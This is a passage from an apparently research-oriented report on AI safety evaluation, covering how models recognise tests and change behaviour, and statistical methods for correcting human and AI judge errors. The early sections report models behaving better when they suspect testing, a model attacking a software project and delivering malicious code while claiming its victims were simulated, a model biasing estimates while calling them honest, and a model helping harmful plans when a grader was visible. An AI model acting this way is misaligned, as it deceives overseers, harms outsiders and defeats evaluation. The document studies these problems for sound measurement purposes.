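where b is the starting level for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's setting. The largest effects came from goals in the instructions, conflicts between the AI's goals and people's, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently. Implied human review was not among them. This is evidence about one kind of oversight cue, and weaker evidence about recognising a test, because a scenario can look artificial whether or not it mentions a reviewer.

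In the same study, misbehaviour was so rare at first that Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues had to adjust the scenarios until it appeared. They warn that if an evaluator adjusts a scenario until the target misbehaves and only then adds a test notice, misbehaviour will probably fall whatever the notice says, because the evaluator stopped adjusting at an unusually high result. They reduced this problem by making their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features.

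### Announced tests, disguised tests and ordinary use

Announcing a test has less effect on a target that already recognises many tests. In the example, an announcement would raise recognition from 40% to 100%. If the misbehaviour rate is 1% in all recognised runs, overall misbehaviour would fall from 4% to 1%. Dividing this three-point fall by the 0.6 increase in recognition gives five points, the effect of recognition in the runs that the target recognised only because of the announcement. If recognition had no effect, misbehaviour would stay at 4%. An evaluator would need about 420 runs with the announcement and 420 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

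The division assumes that the announcement changes behaviour only by making the target recognise the test. A notice that also sounds like an instruction to behave well would violate that assumption. An announcement also cannot be used to estimate x, because the target had already recognised those runs without it. Estimating x requires a version of the test that the target recognises less often.

A disguised test tries to keep the system from recognising that it is being tested. Adding realistic detail may not help much. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended on whether the task was plausible, rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Developers can also intervene inside the model. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features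 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. Mentions of testing fell and misaligned behaviour rose, which would be expected if recognising tests had been restraining the model. But suppressing these features could also make a model less suspicious of real deception, so the change in behaviour may not be due to test recognition alone.

Researchers can study ordinary use without having to disguise a test, but it is hard to find cases that match the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they handled similar decisions in anonymised logs of real Codex use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage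 points, and that they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

An outside auditor with only the test results would have reported these models as less safe than they were in use. The matching was approximate, so harder situations in the test could explain part of the gap. GPT-5.2 took OpenAI's simulated chats for tests about as rarely as it did real chats. These simulations avoid much of this problem for single replies, but agents have more chances to notice that a tool's responses are inconsistent.

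An evaluator who can't turn cues on and off or see the logs can still compare more and less test-like items within an existing test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on harmful advice and measured how much their answers to a set of questions shifted. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted at least as much as answers to the others. This check takes little effort but is not very sensitive, since Kaplan describes the questions in general as recognisably test-like.

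### Why the causal studies disagree

Experiments on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour have reached different conclusions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and, according to Donnelly and colleagues, found at most small effects on the answers. Schoen and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made similar changes and found an effect on covert actions. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed the remarks and less common when they added them.

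Aranguri and Bloom (2026) concluded that verbalised awareness of being tested inflates measured safety. ram bharadwaj describes part of their evidence, a comparison of two versions of the open-weight model OLMo that shared training data and differed only in some additional training. That extra training might have directly changed both the model's conduct and its remarks about testing, so the comparison cannot establish by itself that the awareness changed the conduct.

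Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers changed. Editing a model's remarks about testing in its reasoning measures the effect of those remarks, but a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning of one until no detectable mention of testing remained, and it still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In the other, a gap of 65.3 points remained. So the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are compatible with strong reactivity. Adding a remark can instead overstate the effect of natural recognition, because the remark may tell the model something it would not otherwise have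 inferred.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what influenced its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in a paired version, below it. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that would trigger the donation. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly describing the answer as honest in its summarised reasoning. The researchers detected this influence by comparing answers across the paired prompts, a method that, like cue toggling, does not rely on the model's account.

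The effect of awareness also depends on what the model thinks the test measures. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. It rose substantially when they named the correct objective and fell when they named a wrong one. Infobae reports that, without any such intervention, the success rate was 61.3% in runs where the model inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% where it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling agents only that they are being evaluated could improve some runs and worsen others, leaving the average unchanged. It also could not raise awareness much, since the models already mentioned testing in most runs.

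*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in Qwen3-32B's responses to requests from the safety dataset FORTRESS. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability rather than a test of boundaries. The study recommends reporting these kinds of awareness separately. An overall awareness rate could stay the same while the mix of the two kinds, and the model's behaviour, changed.

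Reactivity also varies between models, as the two versions of Fable show, and it can make a model behave worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed, automatically graded tasks. The model refused to help ordinary users with harmful plans, but helped when it was told in a prompt that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that recognised tests always understate misbehaviour, or apply one model's correction to another.

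The choice of task may explain some of the remaining disagreement. If a model almost never misbehaves on a task, telling it that it is being tested can barely reduce the misbehavior. Covert actions in a long agent task probably leave more room for change than answers to short questions do.

### The replay of the July 2026 attack

The UK AI Security Institute's replay of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project, published in October 2026, tested a related cue. Mythos 5 had often said that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it attacked because it thought they were part of the test, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Such evidence changed what the model said when asked, but not how often it attacked. Forbidding the attack did make it less frequent, so the experiment could detect a change in behaviour.

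Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the stated belief was partly a justification for continuing. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the project's maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from an instruction file for an AI coding tool that the maintainer was an AI agent, although people who use such tools keep the same files. If the decision to attack encouraged the belief, then a correlation between remarks about simulation and misbehaviour would overstate how much the belief affects behaviour. The replay covers only one incident, and its tool responses were simulated, so some unmentioned suspicion may have remained in every version.

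The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, the later Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently say whether the later models had become safer or better at recognising the test.

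They also distinguish suspicion of an alignment test from suspicion that the surroundings are simulated, because a model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes nobody can be hurt may behave worse. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted delivery in 32%. Its rate of attempted delivery could be lower in a real network, but the simulation cannot show by how much.

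For a later model that never attacked, the most informative runs are those in which it showed no sign of recognising a test, and there may be few of them. If a model showed such signs in 80 of 100 runs and attacked in none of the other 20, the upper 95% limit on its attack rate in runs without those signs would still be about 14%. Even that limit would be too low if the model had recognised some of the 20 as tests without saying so.

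## Estimating the errors of human and AI judges

Most of the misbehaviour rates that evaluators compare, in tests or in ordinary use, come from counting the verdicts of a judge, either a person or an AI model. Judges make mistakes, and if a judge makes more of them in one setting than in another, the target will seem to change its behaviour when only the judging has changed. An evaluator can estimate these errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with expert labels, or from the pattern of agreement among several judges. The second method is cheaper, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for AI judges.

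### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose a judge either flags a transcript as misbehaviour or passes it. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the judge flags. *Specificity*, t, is the share of the other transcripts that it passes. A *confusion matrix* counts the transcripts in each combination of truth and verdict. The invented matrix below is for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 reviewing 1,000 chat transcripts, 100 of which contain misbehaviour.

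| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 80 | 20 |
| No misbehaviour | 18 | 882 |

The judge flags 98 transcripts, close to the true 100, but only because 18 false flags nearly make up for the 20 cases it missed. If the true misbehaviour rate is m, the share that the judge flags is

f = m × s + (1 − m) × (1 − t)

Solving for m gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges:

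m = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example this is 0.078 / 0.78, or 10%. The denominator is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad transcripts equally often. When J is small, the correction is unstable because dividing by J magnifies any error in f, s or t.

### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate judges' error rates from several judges' verdicts on the same items, without knowing the correct verdicts. In their *latent class model*, each transcript belongs to an unobserved class, here misbehaviour or no misbehaviour, and each judge has one confusion matrix that applies to every transcript. The model also assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true class, so one judge missing a case of misbehaviour doesn't make another judge more likely to miss it.

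The estimation alternates between guessing the truth and guessing the judges' errors:

1. Give each transcript a starting probability of misbehaviour, w, such as the share of judges who flagged it.
2. Set m to the average w. Set each judge's sensitivity to the total w of the transcripts that judge flagged, divided by the total w of all transcripts. Set the specificity in the same way, using 1 − w and the transcripts the judge passed.
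3. Recalculate w for each transcript. The odds of misbehaviour are m / (1 − m), multiplied by s / (1 − t) for each judge who flagged it and by (1 − s) / t for each judge who passed it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step gives better judges more weight. Suppose m is 10%, judges A and B have the error rates above, and judge C has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9. The probability of misbehaviour is then 34% if only A flags a transcript and 2% if only C flags it, although a majority vote would treat the two cases alike.

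Two judges are not enough to estimate the error rates. Their two flag rates and the rate at which both flag the same transcript give three numbers, but m and two error rates for each judge make five unknowns. Three judges give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough for a solution but leaves no data to test whether the errors are independent. The evaluator must also assume that the judges do better than chance, because the data fit equally well if the two classes are swapped and every judge does worse than chance.

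Later models add other kinds of bias. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimate an AI judge's preference for whichever answer it sees first by showing it each pair of answers in both orders, which doesn't require knowing which answer is better. If the log-odds of choosing one answer are 1.4 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the judge's preference for the answer itself is the average, 0.8, and the effect of position is half the difference, 0.6. For human raters, though, their model keeps Dawid and Skene's assumption that a rater's confusion matrix does not vary with context, which an evaluator comparing contexts needs to check.

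### How judge error imitates context-dependence

Suppose the judge from the chat example also reads AI agent transcripts, which are longer and full of tool output. Its sensitivity there is only 0.5 and its specificity is 0.9. The true misbehaviour rate is 10% in both settings.

| | Chat | Agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| True misbehaviour rate | 10% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour the judge flags | 8.0% | 5.0% |
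| False flags | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Reported rate | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The judge misses more misbehaviour in the agent transcripts than in chat but still reports more of it, because 64% of its flags in the agent transcripts are false. An evaluator who didn't correct for these errors would conclude that the target behaves worse as an agent. Errors can also hide a real difference. If the judge had reported a rate of 14% in both settings, the true rates would be 15.4% in chat and 10% in the agent transcripts.

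A judge with the same s and t in both settings could not have produced this result. Its reported gap would equal J times the true gap, so it would understate a real difference but would never show a difference where none exists or reverse its direction. A mediocre judge whose error rates stay the same is therefore safer for comparing contexts than a better one whose error rates change.

Correcting the agent figure with the error rates from chat makes matters worse, giving (0.14 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 15.4%. The false gap grows from 4.2 points to 5.4. In general, the bias of a correction carried over from an old setting to a new one is

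[m × (s_new − s_old) + (1 − m) × (t_old − t_new)] / J_old

where m is the true rate in the new setting. As Lee and colleagues show, a change in how common misbehaviour is does no harm by itself. The correction fails when s or t changes, unless the two changes happen to cancel.

### When a correction may be carried over

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives this bias for evaluators who measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every agent. It cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. In that analysis, three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Long runs may also involve different tasks and agents, so length may not be the cause. Either way, an agent that takes longer routes would look less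 successful than it is.

The proposed remedy assumes that a judge's errors depend on whether a run succeeded and on features of the run such as its length, type of task and number of tool calls, but not otherwise on which agent produced it. The evaluator can then group runs by these features, correct the judge's results in each group using its error rates for that group, and average the corrected results. This requires expert-labelled successes and failures in every group that the new agent's runs fall into. In a simulation with 48 groups, increasing the number of labels from 600 to 4,800 raised the share of the new agent's runs in such groups from 21% to 81% and reduced the average error from 19 percentage points to 8. When experts instead labelled a random 12% of the new agent's runs, the error was about 2 points.

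Ameur and colleagues turn this into a protocol, of which these are the main steps:

1. Decide which tasks the conclusion should apply to, and keep the results for each task.
2. If there is money for expert labels, label a random sample of the new agent's runs, with known selection probabilities.
3. Check that the judge can still tell successes from failures in each group, and that the labels include both.
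4. If there is a random sample, base the estimate on it. Otherwise, carry over the correction only to groups that the older labels cover, and report a range for the rest.
5. Rank one agent above another only if the ranking holds throughout their ranges.

In an example without a new sample, the groups with labels contributed 44.5 percentage points to an agent's success rate. The groups without labels held 20% of its runs, so the rate had to be between 44.5%, if all those runs failed, and 64.5%, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

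When experts label a random sample of runs, the method predicts the outcome of every run from the judge's verdict. For each labelled run, it then adds the difference between the label and the prediction, divided by the run's chance of selection. The average is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the experts' labels correct the predictions. An ordinary 95% interval requires a fixed stopping point, however. In simulations where an evaluator recalculated this interval after each of 3,000 runs, the true rate stayed inside all of the intervals only 53.5% of the time. With wider intervals designed for repeated checking, it did so 99.5% of the time.

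These results come mostly from simulations. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested real coding agents on 250 software issues, comparing 20 pairs of successive versions or configurations. AI judges read the agents' patches, and the projects' own tests served as the reference. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of this increase may be noise, since dividing by J also magnifies sampling error in s and t. But the judges' errors did vary with the agent, as they accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. In eight of 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge found an improvement that the tests could not establish. On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural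 habit that the reference score ignored.

Re-scoring a fixed set of anchor transcripts would not have detected any of this. Those transcripts stay the same when the agent changes, so re-scoring them can show that the judge is stable but not that it is accurate on new output.

### Ratings on a scale

A judge who rates transcripts from 1 to 5 has a confusion matrix with 25 cells, most of which stay nearly empty in a sample of a few hundred items. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, describes each judge with five numbers: four thresholds between neighbouring ratings, and one number for how strongly the ratings track quality. On 1,600 news summaries, the results of this method and Dawid-Skene correlated almost equally with human ratings, at 0.556 and 0.555. On samples of 50 summaries, the correlation for Dawid-Skene fell to 0.529, barely better than a plain average of the judges, while the correlation for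 Ahn's method fell only to 0.550.

The *many-facet Rasch model* is simpler still, because it assumes that all judges track quality equally strongly. For a judge who rates a transcript on one question of a rubric,

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of a rating of k, θ is the quality of the transcript, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on that question, α is the judge's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between k − 1 and k. The last four are on the same log-odds scale. If two judges differ in severity by 0.7, the harsher judge's odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are about half the other's, for any transcript and question.

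The evaluator can detect a judge whose standard shifts between contexts by subtracting one more term, β, for each pairing of judge and context. If judge A's β is 0 in chat and 0.7 in agent transcripts, A is harsher on agents than A's chat ratings would suggest. β measures A's harshness relative to the other judges who rated the same transcripts. If all the judges become harsher on agent transcripts by the same amount, the model lowers θ for those transcripts instead, which looks like worse behaviour by the target. Distinguishing shared harshness from worse behaviour requires a standard from outside the panel.

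Sachdeva and Boudol used the human scale from their hate-speech study as that standard for nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated 5,990 comments on ten survey questions. Higher ratings meant more hateful, so a model with a higher α tended to rate the same comment as less hateful. On a smaller set of comments, all nine models had a lower α than the median human rater.

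The researchers then added a term for each pairing of a model with one of 14 groups that the comments targeted, such as a religion or a gender. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. With so many comments, even a small shift can be significant, but some shifts were in the same direction for every model. All nine models more readily rated comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted. Without the human standard, much of this shared slant would probably have been mistaken for a property of the comments. The human raters may have slants of their own, which this method treats as correct.

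A judge's reaction to one context can decide a study's result. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a benchmark of how well models adapt to context, a panel of AI judges found a gap of 78.3 points in a comparison concerning national security confidentiality. The judgments of one panel member, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed almost no gap (75.0% versus 75.6%). The study treats the result as illustrative only.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

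Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of k judges all have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent judges it would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

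In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. As k grows, n approaches 1 / r, or about 2.6, so a panel with the same average correlation could not match three independent judges, however many models it included.

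The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. Combining the votes with the Dawid-Skene model gave only 70.7%. Choosing one model per developer did not help, since the models in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. By a rougher estimate, ten people labelling the same sentences were equivalent to nearly six. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the correlation could be different for newer judges. Kohli found that about 200 items with known answers are enough for a stable estimate of n.

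Shared errors bias the Dawid-Skene model's estimates because it infers the truth from agreement between judges. Suppose that 10% of transcripts in both chat and agent use contain misbehaviour, and that the judges make no errors except in agent use, where 40% of the misbehaviour is of a kind that none of them recognises. The judges will agree on every transcript, so the model will estimate that they never err and that the misbehaviour rate is 10% in chat and 6% in agent use. A new judge who did recognise the missed cases would appear to be raising false alarms.

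### Ranges instead of a single estimate

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines what a panel's verdicts can establish if the judges' errors may be correlated in any way. Without outside information, any true rate of bad transcripts from 0% to 100% fits the data, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that judges flag bad transcripts at least as often as good ones does not help, since they could still flag both equally often.

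Minimum levels of accuracy do help. If a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, the true rate m must satisfy

(f + b − 1) / b ≤ m ≤ f / a

The upper limit holds because the judge flags at least a share a of the misbehaviour, so f cannot be less than m × a. The lower limit holds because the judge wrongly flags at most a share 1 − b of the good transcripts. Neither limit requires the judges to be independent.

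Suppose the evaluator knows only that the accuracy of the judge in the earlier example is no worse than the figures given. The true rate is then between 8.0% and 12.3% in chat and between 4.4% and 28% in the agent transcripts. These ranges overlap, so the reports of 9.8% and 14% do not show that behaviour differs between the two settings.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Its sensitivity of 0.795 and specificity of 0.871 gave a range of 49.7% to 70.7% for the toxic share, which widened to 46.8% to 74.4% after allowing for uncertainty in those two figures. Adding two weaker models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, did not narrow the range. Keeping only the number of votes for each response, and not which model cast them, widened the range to 34.8% to 73.1%, so evaluators should store each judge's verdict separately.

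### Repeated verdicts from one model

Asking one AI judge the same question many times adds even less information than asking several judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models decide whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the main set of 150 answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. By the formula above, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

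If a judge errs 20% of the time and its ten verdicts are independent, they should split roughly eight to two on a typical item. The verdicts are usually near-unanimous, even when they are wrong, so a latent class model that assumes independence gives an error rate near zero. The model's 95% interval for the rate of accepting wrong answers missed the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

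Zhang and Martinez propose a *beta-binomial* model, in which each item has its own chance of being accepted. These chances vary around one average for correct answers and another for wrong ones. One extra parameter, the correlation between verdicts on the same item, sets how widely they vary, and estimating it along with the averages generally takes at least five verdicts per item. On the main set, the model's intervals contained the true rate of accepting wrong answers in 19 of 21 cases, but they were 53 points wide on average. The model also fails when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten verdicts per item, it estimated the sum of the two error rates as about 0.06 when the true sum was 0.25.

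A few expert labels improved the estimates more than further verdicts could. For judges that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, labels on 5% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 percentage points to 3. The real benefit is smaller, because the researchers chose items whose share of correct answers matched that of the whole set, and a random sample would not match it exactly. The labels did not help identify which of the remaining answers were right.

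### How many expert labels each context needs

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, on randomly chosen items that the evaluator has not used to tune the judge. When misbehaviour is rare, that minimum is far too low to estimate sensitivity. At a misbehaviour rate of 10%, 30 transcripts contain about three cases. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.8 to within ten points either way takes about 60 cases, which requires about 600 random transcripts.

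To estimate the misbehaviour rate itself, suppose the judge has read a very large number of transcripts and experts have labelled n₁ with misbehaviour and n₀ without. Using the variance formula from Lee and colleagues, the 95% margin of the corrected rate is about

1.96 × √[m² × s(1 − s) / n₁ + (1 − m)² × t(1 − t) / n₀] / J

The first row of the table below uses this formula for the judge in the earlier example, with 200 random transcripts labelled in each setting. The second uses only the experts' labels. The third combines the two in the way Ameur and colleagues recommend.

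| Method | Margin in chat | Margin in agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, corrected with s and t | ±3.3 points | ±11.3 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Labels and verdicts combined | ±2.6 points | ±3.9 points |

Correcting the weak judge in the agent setting is much worse than ignoring it. Even the best combination helps little there, which fits Li's finding that adding a judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval for a comparison by only 5%. To estimate the difference between the two settings to within two points, an evaluator would need about 1,100 labels in each setting with the judge and about 1,700 without it.

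Each context needs its own labels unless there is evidence that the judge's errors are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges behaved very differently on mathematics and biology questions from the same benchmark, and recommends estimating a judge's quality on each model before using one set of labels for several models.

The experts' labels can be wrong too. In the toxicity data, each of three human annotators missed between 14% and 21% of the responses that the experts ultimately judged toxic. An evaluator who calibrates a judge against one annotator adopts that person's errors, including any tendency to be stricter in some contexts than in others. Having several experts label each item independently and then settle their disagreements reduces this risk, but each label costs more. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM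 Judges*, Kim (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment, where what counts as a fault depends partly on values.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Sending experts only the transcripts on which the judges disagree reduces the experts' work, but it misses the cases where the judges agree and are wrong. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

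Judges can also agree closely in their ratings when the scale does not work. The nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study agreed closely about whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758). But the thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more hateful comment.

Some warning signs of judge error can be checked without labels. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) score the risk of a panel's decision by checking whether the judges are uncertain, whether each judge's confidence fits the other judges' answers, and whether verdicts change when the order of the answers or the rubric changes. On questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, the panel was wrong 23.0% of the time overall and 6.2% of the time on the half with the lowest risk scores. On Chatbot Arena, where the reference was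 human preference, the figures were 34.3% and 19.5%. Such a score can be used to find where expert labels would be most useful, but the experts should also label a random share of the transcripts that look safe, as in an audit guided by a classifier.

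## Reading a table of several traits rated by several observers

Expert labels are costly, but when observers rate several traits of the same AI systems, their ratings provide some evidence about their errors. If a laboratory thinks badly of a system, it may score that system lower on honesty, tact and accuracy alike. Its scores for the three traits will then rise and fall together more than the systems' behaviour justifies.

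*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a table for psychological tests that lists the correlation between every pair of scores when several observers, or other methods of measurement, each cover several traits. The table shows how much of a score is specific to one observer. By itself, it doesn't show whether that part is bias or real behaviour in a setting that only this observer saw.

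### The blocks of the matrix

Suppose users rate a set of AI systems in deployed products, laboratory evaluators rate the same systems in internal tests, and an outside auditor rates them in a sandbox. All three give each system one score for sycophancy and one for deception. The table below shows invented correlations between these scores across systems.

| | Users: sycophancy | Users: deception | Laboratory: sycophancy | Laboratory: deception | Auditor: sycophancy | Auditor: deception |
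|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users: sycophancy | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Users: deception | 0.55 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Laboratory: sycophancy | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.75) | | | |
| Laboratory: deception | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | (0.75) | | |
| Auditor: sycophancy | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Auditor: deception | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between an observer's scores and the same observer's repeat scores. Each 0.35 is the correlation between two observers' scores for the same trait, and Campbell and Fiske call a line of these figures a *validity diagonal*. Each 0.55 is the correlation between one observer's scores for the two traits. Each 0.15 is the correlation between one observer's scores for one trait and a different observer's scores for the other.

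Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a table:

1. Different observers' scores for the same trait should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at 0.35.
2. That correlation should be higher than the one between different traits and different observers. It is, since 0.35 exceeds 0.15.
3. It should ideally also be higher than the correlation between different traits rated by one observer. It isn't, since 0.35 is below 0.55.
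4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whoever rates them. Checking this takes at least three traits, because two traits have only one relationship.

Many real tables look as bad as this one or worse. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

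The method also needs many AI systems. With 30, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.35 runs from about −0.01 to 0.63, and narrowing it to about ±0.1 takes about 300 systems. The systems must also differ enough in the traits. If nearly all of them rarely deceive, the correlations for deception will be low even when the observers are good.

### Two explanations for the same correlations

An observer's general severity doesn't affect this table, because subtracting a point from all of a laboratory's scores changes no correlation. The context effect (C), the observer effect (O) and the observer's slant towards the context (CO) are the same for every system in a column, so they don't affect the correlations. The remaining differences between systems come from each system's disposition (S), its specific reaction to a context (SC), an observer's slant towards that system (SO) and random error.

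If these parts are independent and add up, the correlations divide the variance of each score as follows:

| Part of the score | Share of variance | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Common to both traits and all observers | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Specific to the trait, common to all observers | 0.20 | 0.35 − 0.15 |
| Specific to the observer, common to both traits | 0.40 | 0.55 − 0.15 |
| Random error | 0.25 | 1 − 0.75 |

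The 0.40 is the *method effect*, and it could come entirely from a *halo*, an overall impression that affects an observer's scores for every trait. Users who like a system would score it low on both sycophancy and deception, and users who dislike it would score it high on both. If the laboratory and the auditor formed their impressions independently, the halo would raise the correlation within each observer by 0.40 and leave the correlations between observers unchanged.

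The 0.40 could also come entirely from context. Some systems might flatter and deceive more in long private chats, and others might do both more in a sandbox. Three perfectly unbiased observers would then produce the same table, because each saw a different setting. In both cases

correlation between traits within one observer = 0.15 + var(SO) + var(SC)

and the table fixes only the sum of the last two terms.

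Part of the 0.40 may arise because an observer scores both traits from the same few transcripts, so one flattering lie raises both scores. Campbell and Fiske noticed a similar problem in a personality inventory that counted the same answer towards several traits. An evaluator can avoid this overlap by scoring sycophancy and deception on separate random samples.

A crossed design can separate halo from context. Suppose the auditor also rates the deployed products. If the auditor carries a halo from one setting to the other, their sycophancy scores in the sandbox would correlate at 0.55 with their deception scores for the products. If the method effect is due to context, the correlation would be only 0.15.

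Campbell and Fiske reproduce a 1954 dataset that comes close to this design. Apparently the same observers rated 125 people's popularity and expansiveness in both a group session and a role play. Their ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.84 and 0.73 within a situation, and still at 0.58 and 0.66 between situations. The observers' ratings of one trait correlated at only 0.01 to 0.28 with the other trait as measured by the participants' own choices and guesses. Most of the method effect therefore seems to have come from the observers, although the two situations may also have been alike.

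### The dispute over method effects

Psychologists have traditionally treated method effects as contamination, which implies that the remedy for disagreement is more judges. In the invented table, all observers share 35% of the variance in a sycophancy score. Averaging ten such observers, each in a different setting, would raise that share to 84%. The higher share is an improvement if the 0.40 is halo, but not if it is context.

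Campbell and Fiske themselves were less strict. They wrote that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure, and that when measures fail to agree, the trait may actually be several tendencies, each tied to its own situation. One of their examples also shows that a method effect need not involve anyone's opinion. When rats' hunger and thirst were both measured with an activity wheel, the two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a repeat test. The effect probably reflects how much each rat runs in wheels.

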